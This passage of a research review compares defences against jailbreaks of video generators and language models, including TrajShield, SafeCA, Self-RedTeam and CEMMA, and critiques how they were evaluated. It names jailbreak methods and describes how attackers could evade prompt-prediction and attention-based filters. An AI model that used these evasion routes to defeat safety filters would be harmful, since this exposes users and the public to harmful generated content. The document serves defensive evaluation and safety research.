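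A prompt about two people arguing in a car park contains nothing forbidden, but a video model may turn the scene into a fight. In *TrajShield*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) try to predict such developments before the model generates anything. Their defence changes only the prompt, so it also works with commercial services.

A language model first separates the parts of the scene that stay the same, such as the people and the place, from the events. It describes the events as a beginning, a middle and an end, and fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. It then rates three risks at each moment, from 0 to 1:

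- content: whether the moment is harmful in itself;
- change: whether the step from the previous moment is an escalation;
- outlook: whether the scene would become harmful if it continued.

The highest of the three is the risk for that moment. In this example, the numbers are invented and the threshold is 0.6.

| Moment | Content | Change | Outlook | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people argue | 0.1 | None yet | 0.4 | 0.4 |
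| One pushes the other | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| They fight | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The average for the second moment is only 0.5, so a defence that averaged the risks would miss the escalation until the fight. TrajShield finds the first moment above the threshold and rewrites the events from there. The argument might end in a tense stand-off instead, with the same people in the same place. If no moment exceeds the threshold, TrajShield passes the original prompt to the video model.

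#### Results on six services

Zou and colleagues used 700 unaltered prompts from T2VSafetyBench. They compared TrajShield with three simpler defences on three services.

| Service | No added defence | Keyword list | Text classifier | Ordinary rewriting | TrajShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixVerse 5.5 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 45.9% | 31.3% | 15.6% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.3% | 58.7% | 34.6% | 42.2% | 16.0% |
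| Sora 2 | 90.7% | 82.4% | 68.3% | 51.6% | 20.9% |

On the other three services, TrajShield lowered the attack success rate from 68.9% to 18.1% (Hailuo 2.3), from 51.4% to 17.6% (Kling 2.1) and from 69.9% to 18.3% (Seedance 1.5 Pro). Human ratings of the clips from PixVerse, Veo and Sora were within two percentage points of the automated ones.

The rates without TrajShield are much higher than in other studies. On Sora 2, Peng and colleagues measured about 33% for unaltered prompts from the same benchmark. The two groups used different samples and judges, and possibly different versions of the services. A rate of 33% cannot fall by 70 percentage points, so the size of TrajShield's benefit depends heavily on the test.

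TrajShield clearly does better than ordinary rewriting, but it is less certain that reasoning about time is the cause. Averaged over the six services, attack success fell by about 52 points both in the three categories about sequences of events (from 66.6% to 14.3%) and in the other eleven (from 71.2% to 18.7%).

When Zou and colleagues removed the defence's final rewriting stage, prompts about sequences of actions succeeded 64% of the time on Kling, compared with 28% with no defence. They do not explain this result, but the remaining stages may have made the harm more explicit by spelling out events not stated in the original prompt.

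The defence's effect on harmless requests was measured using clips made from 300 descriptions of everyday activities. The score for how well the clips matched their prompts changed from 0.719 to 0.717 on PixVerse, from 0.717 to 0.701 on Veo and from 0.715 to 0.716 on Sora. These changes are small, but everyday activities are easy cases. A film-maker's request for a quarrel or a car chase is more likely to trigger a needless rewrite.

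#### Attacks designed for video

Zou and colleagues also tested prompts from four jailbreak methods. On Sora 2 without TrajShield, SceneSplit succeeded 93.3% of the time and a newer attack, SPARK, succeeded 95.1% of the time. With TrajShield, success rates for all the attacks ranged from about 6% to 21% across the six services.

This is good evidence that the defence can handle disguises its designers did not write. But Zou and colleagues describe no attacker trained against TrajShield. Such an attacker could earn its reward by finding prompts for which the language model predicts a harmless scene but the video model produces a harmful one.

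### SafeCA: regulating attention during generation

*SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) works inside the video model, so it can respond to how the model uses the prompt. It acts on cross-attention, the mechanism through which the prompt influences the video. At each denoising step, every part of the unfinished clip receives a mixture of information from the prompt's words, and the attention weights determine how much each word contributes.

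Liang and colleagues compared 128 jailbreak prompts with 128 ordinary ones and found that their attention patterns moved apart as denoising went on. The difference was largest in the deeper layers. SafeCA therefore records the patterns that ordinary prompts produce at selected steps and layers, then looks for unusual values when a new prompt arrives. For an attention value *a*, it calculates

*z* = (*a* − usual average) / usual standard deviation

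If *z* is above a threshold τ, SafeCA multiplies the word's contribution by

exp(−γ · (*z* − τ))

where γ sets the strength of the suppression. With γ at 0.7, the value Liang and colleagues used, a word that exceeds the threshold by 2 keeps about a quarter of its influence. Two further corrections keep each word's attention within a normal range and reduce its influence when the overall pattern is unusual.

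#### Before and after SafeCA

| Source of the prompts | No defence | SafeCA |
|---|---|---|
| T2VSafetyBench | 54.3% | 23.9% |
| SneakyPrompt, adapted to video | 57.1% | 18.3% |
| AutoDAN, adapted to video | 61.1% | 20.5% |
| DACA, adapted to video | 25.6% | 9.5% |
| T2V-OptJail | 59.3% | 24.3% |

(The paper's summary mentions a reduction of about 20%. That figure compares SafeCA with T2VShield, an earlier defence, and the reduction compared with no defence is much larger.)

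SneakyPrompt, a reinforcement-learning attack, fell from 57.1% to 18.3% under SafeCA. This is limited evidence that SafeCA resists such attacks, because Liang and colleagues do not describe training SneakyPrompt's policy with the defence in place. The adapted attacks were also mostly weak before the defence was applied. SneakyPrompt did only 3 points better than the benchmark's own prompts, and DACA did far worse than those prompts.

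The difference in attention is a property of particular jailbreak prompts, whose makers had no reason to avoid it. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning against a model with SafeCA would learn to prefer prompts with ordinary attention patterns, if any of them still produced harmful clips.

#### The effect on ordinary clips

SafeCA adds about 0.1 seconds per clip, compared with 17.1 seconds for T2VShield, but it considerably changes clips made from harmless prompts. With SafeCA, clips from 100 such prompts scored 0.34 on a scale where 1 means the frames are the same as without a defence. T2VShield scored 0.38, and a keyword list, which rarely affects a harmless prompt, scored 1.

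The clips that SafeCA changes are not necessarily worse. On another measure, the difference in meaning was 0.032, where 0 means no change, and the clips were slightly smoother over time than without SafeCA. Still, the design makes some interference with harmless requests unavoidable. Liang and colleagues give the 85th percentile of ordinary values as an example threshold, which 15% of ordinary values exceed by definition, and SafeCA checks many steps and layers for each clip.

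### After generation: checking the whole video

An output filter checks the finished clip, so the wording of the prompt cannot mislead it directly. Zou and colleagues give definitions that separate the two kinds of check. A single-frame check blocks a clip if

unsafe(frame *t*) = 1 for any *t*

A whole-video check also blocks it if

unsafe(frames *a* to *b*) = 1 for any start *a* and end *b*

Suppose a video shows one person leaving a bag on a seat and another picking it up and hurrying away. Every frame shows an ordinary bag, and many show an ordinary person holding it. To recognise a theft, the check has to keep the frames in order, identify the bag as the same one throughout, and detect that the person carrying it has changed. It may also need frames from far apart in the clip.

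Checking every stretch of consecutive frames separately would be slow, because sixteen frames, or two per second of an eight-second clip, contain 136 of them. A practical check would give one video-reading model all the frames in sequence, but the model could still miss the harm, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's low detection rate in *Distributed Implicit Harm* showed. Kang and colleagues' single-frame filter doesn't show that checking frames individually is enough, because the harmful requests in their test were printed in the videos.

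There is little direct evidence that whole-video checks work as a defence. T2VShield combines such a check with a stage that rewrites the prompt. In a comparison by Liang et al., T2VShield lowered the attack success rate on T2VSafetyBench from 54.3% to 29.7%, but they did not test the two stages separately. Ma et al. and Zou et al. discuss SafeWatch, a model that judges finished videos against a written policy, but neither group compares its own defence with SafeWatch.

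Checking clips after generation is expensive for the operator, who pays to generate even the clips that are blocked. It also makes training expensive for an attacker who pays per clip. A prompt filter can reject an attempt almost immediately, but an attacker with a copy of the filter can practise on it without generating any video.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Training can also make the target harder to attack. In Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in June 2025, one language model plays both attacker and defender, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method only on text models.

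The model first acts as the attacker and rewrites a harmful or harmless request. It then acts as the defender and answers the rewritten request without access to the attacker's reasoning. A judge decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. If each part of the reward is worth 1 point, the defender's score is as follows.

| Request | Answer | Defender's score |
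|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker receives the opposite score, so it gains when it tricks the defender into giving a harmful answer or refusing a harmless request. This discourages the defender from refusing everything. Both roles also earn rewards for following the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless requests harmless.

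#### The equilibrium guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of this game. An unsafe answer has a reward of −1, any safe answer has at least 0, and a refusal always counts as safe. The defender tries to maximise the average reward and the attacker to minimise it. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

The proof assumes that an equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt and derives a contradiction:

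- the attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the average reward down to −1;
- at equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the average reward must be −1;
- the defender could refuse every prompt and receive at least 0;
- the defender could therefore do better, so this was not an equilibrium.

An equilibrium defender must then answer every prompt safely. This conclusion depends on several conditions that real training may not meet.

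The theorem's safety guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, which the theorem does not show will happen. It also requires an attacker that can send any prompt, whereas the trained attacker only rewrites the requests it receives and may never find some weaknesses. Safety is defined by the judge's verdicts, so a defender at equilibrium could still give harmful answers that the judge misses.

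The proof also treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, while language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a defender answers one prompt perfectly nine times out of ten, for a reward of 1, and unsafely the tenth time, for a reward of −1. Its average reward is 0.8, so the attacker has no reason to send that prompt if another prompt gives a lower average. The game can therefore be at equilibrium even though the defender sometimes answers unsafely.

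Liu and colleagues argue that the guarantee also holds when the defender may not refuse harmless requests. The published proof does not quite cover this case, because it relies on a defender that refuses everything. The proof would work with a defender that refuses all harmful requests and answers the rest safely, but this adds the assumption that such a defender exists.

If Self-RedTeam were adapted for video generators, a filter would have to refuse requests, and each of the 26,000 requests used in the original method would need at least one clip.

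#### Tests with attacks that respond

Liu and colleagues used three attacks that revise their prompts based on the defended model's answers. PAIR and AutoDAN search for a single prompt, while X-Teaming plans a conversation.

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% to 14.8% | 51.8% to 45.2% | 88% to 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% to 18.5% | 55.5% to 33.6% | 88% to 80% |
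| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% to 10.8% | 17.0% to 10.5% | 76% to 66% |

These tests are more demanding than a list of old prompts, and the gains are uneven. On Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam lowered the success rate of ready-made HarmBench attacks by 42%, from 27.8% to 16.1%. The success rate of X-Teaming attacks fell by only 9%, which amounts to four fewer successes in a test of 50 requests.

Training against a changing attacker helped. Disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public set, succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on a fixed set of attacks, and 37.2% after Self-RedTeam. Self-RedTeam's attacks also stayed more varied. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of them, while an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attempts.

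With the defence, most models answered harmless requests about as often as before. Qwen2.5-14B answered 96.3% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, up from 95.6%, but its rate on a harder set fell from 99.2% to 96.9%. A version of Llama 3.1 whose safety training had been removed answered far fewer requests in the harder set, 80.6% compared with 99.2% before.

Self-RedTeam trained its defender against a reinforcement-learning attacker throughout, but its final tests used searches that do not train a policy. It did not freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it. The new attacker would preferably be built on a different model, because the original attacker shared the defender's weights and may have shared its blind spots.

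### CEMMA: an evolutionary attacker for images and text

*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that read images. Its system, CEMMA, also alternates between attack and defence, but its attacker does not use reinforcement learning. The attacker keeps a population of prompts, selects the most successful ones, and has a language model vary and recombine them. It improves through changes to these prompts, not through updates to a policy.

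After each round, Shi and colleagues pair the successful attacks with refusals, mix them with harmless conversations, and fine-tune the defender on the combined data. They attack the new version in the next round. Only the text changes and the pictures stay fixed, so this process doesn't train the defender against attackers that learn to make better pictures, such as RedDiffuser and STARE.

In a separate experiment, an adaptive attacker's starting prompts succeeded 38.6% of the time against a fixed model, Qwen-VL-Plus, on the public SafeBench set. The best generation of prompts rewritten by GPT-5 succeeded 78.6% of the time, so a developer who tested only the starting prompts would have underestimated the attack's success rate by about half.

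The finished defender did better than one fine-tuned on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on attack types that were not in its training. AdaShield is an existing defence that adds safety instructions to the prompt.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| AdaShield | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| Fixed set of attacks | 7.7% | 0% |
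| CEMMA | 2.5% | 0% |
| CEMMA and AdaShield | 1.3% | 7.5% |

CEMMA matched AdaShield's protection while refusing fewer harmless requests, but the tests were small. The refusal rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of 40 harmless requests. Zero refusals out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Success rates such as 90.9% and 14.3% suggest that some attack types had only about 11 or 7 examples.

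These final tests also used prompts from existing benchmarks. Shi and colleagues do not report rerunning the evolutionary attacker against the finished defender, although they already had the tools to do so.

### Testing a defence with a trained attacker

| Defence | Attacks in the final tests | Could they respond to the defence? | New attacker trained by reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
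| ConceptGuard | Unsafe requests, synonyms and MMA prompts | No | No |
| TrajShield | Benchmark prompts and four jailbreak methods | Not described | No |
| SafeCA | Benchmark prompts and four jailbreak methods | Not described | No |
| Self-RedTeam | Benchmark prompts and three search methods | Yes, for the search methods | No |
| CEMMA | Benchmark prompts | No | No |

To fill the last column, researchers would freeze the defence, put it in front of the target and train an attacker on rewards from the combined system. They would train a second attacker on the undefended target with the same number of queries. The difference between the two success rates would measure how well the defence resists attack, and a longer training run would show whether it only delays the attacker. The researchers would also have to fix the defence's threshold beforehand and report how often it refuses or alters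 harmless requests at that threshold, because a filter that blocks everything would otherwise score best.

For video, much of this training could take place without generating clips. ConceptGuard's detector and TrajShield's predictions need only the request, so an attacker could train against them with little compute and use the video model to check the most promising attempts. TEAR's prompt generator already targets harmful sequences of events, so it would be a natural choice for testing TrajShield. SafeCA would take more compute to test, since the attacker would need at least partly generated clips to see the effect of each attempt.
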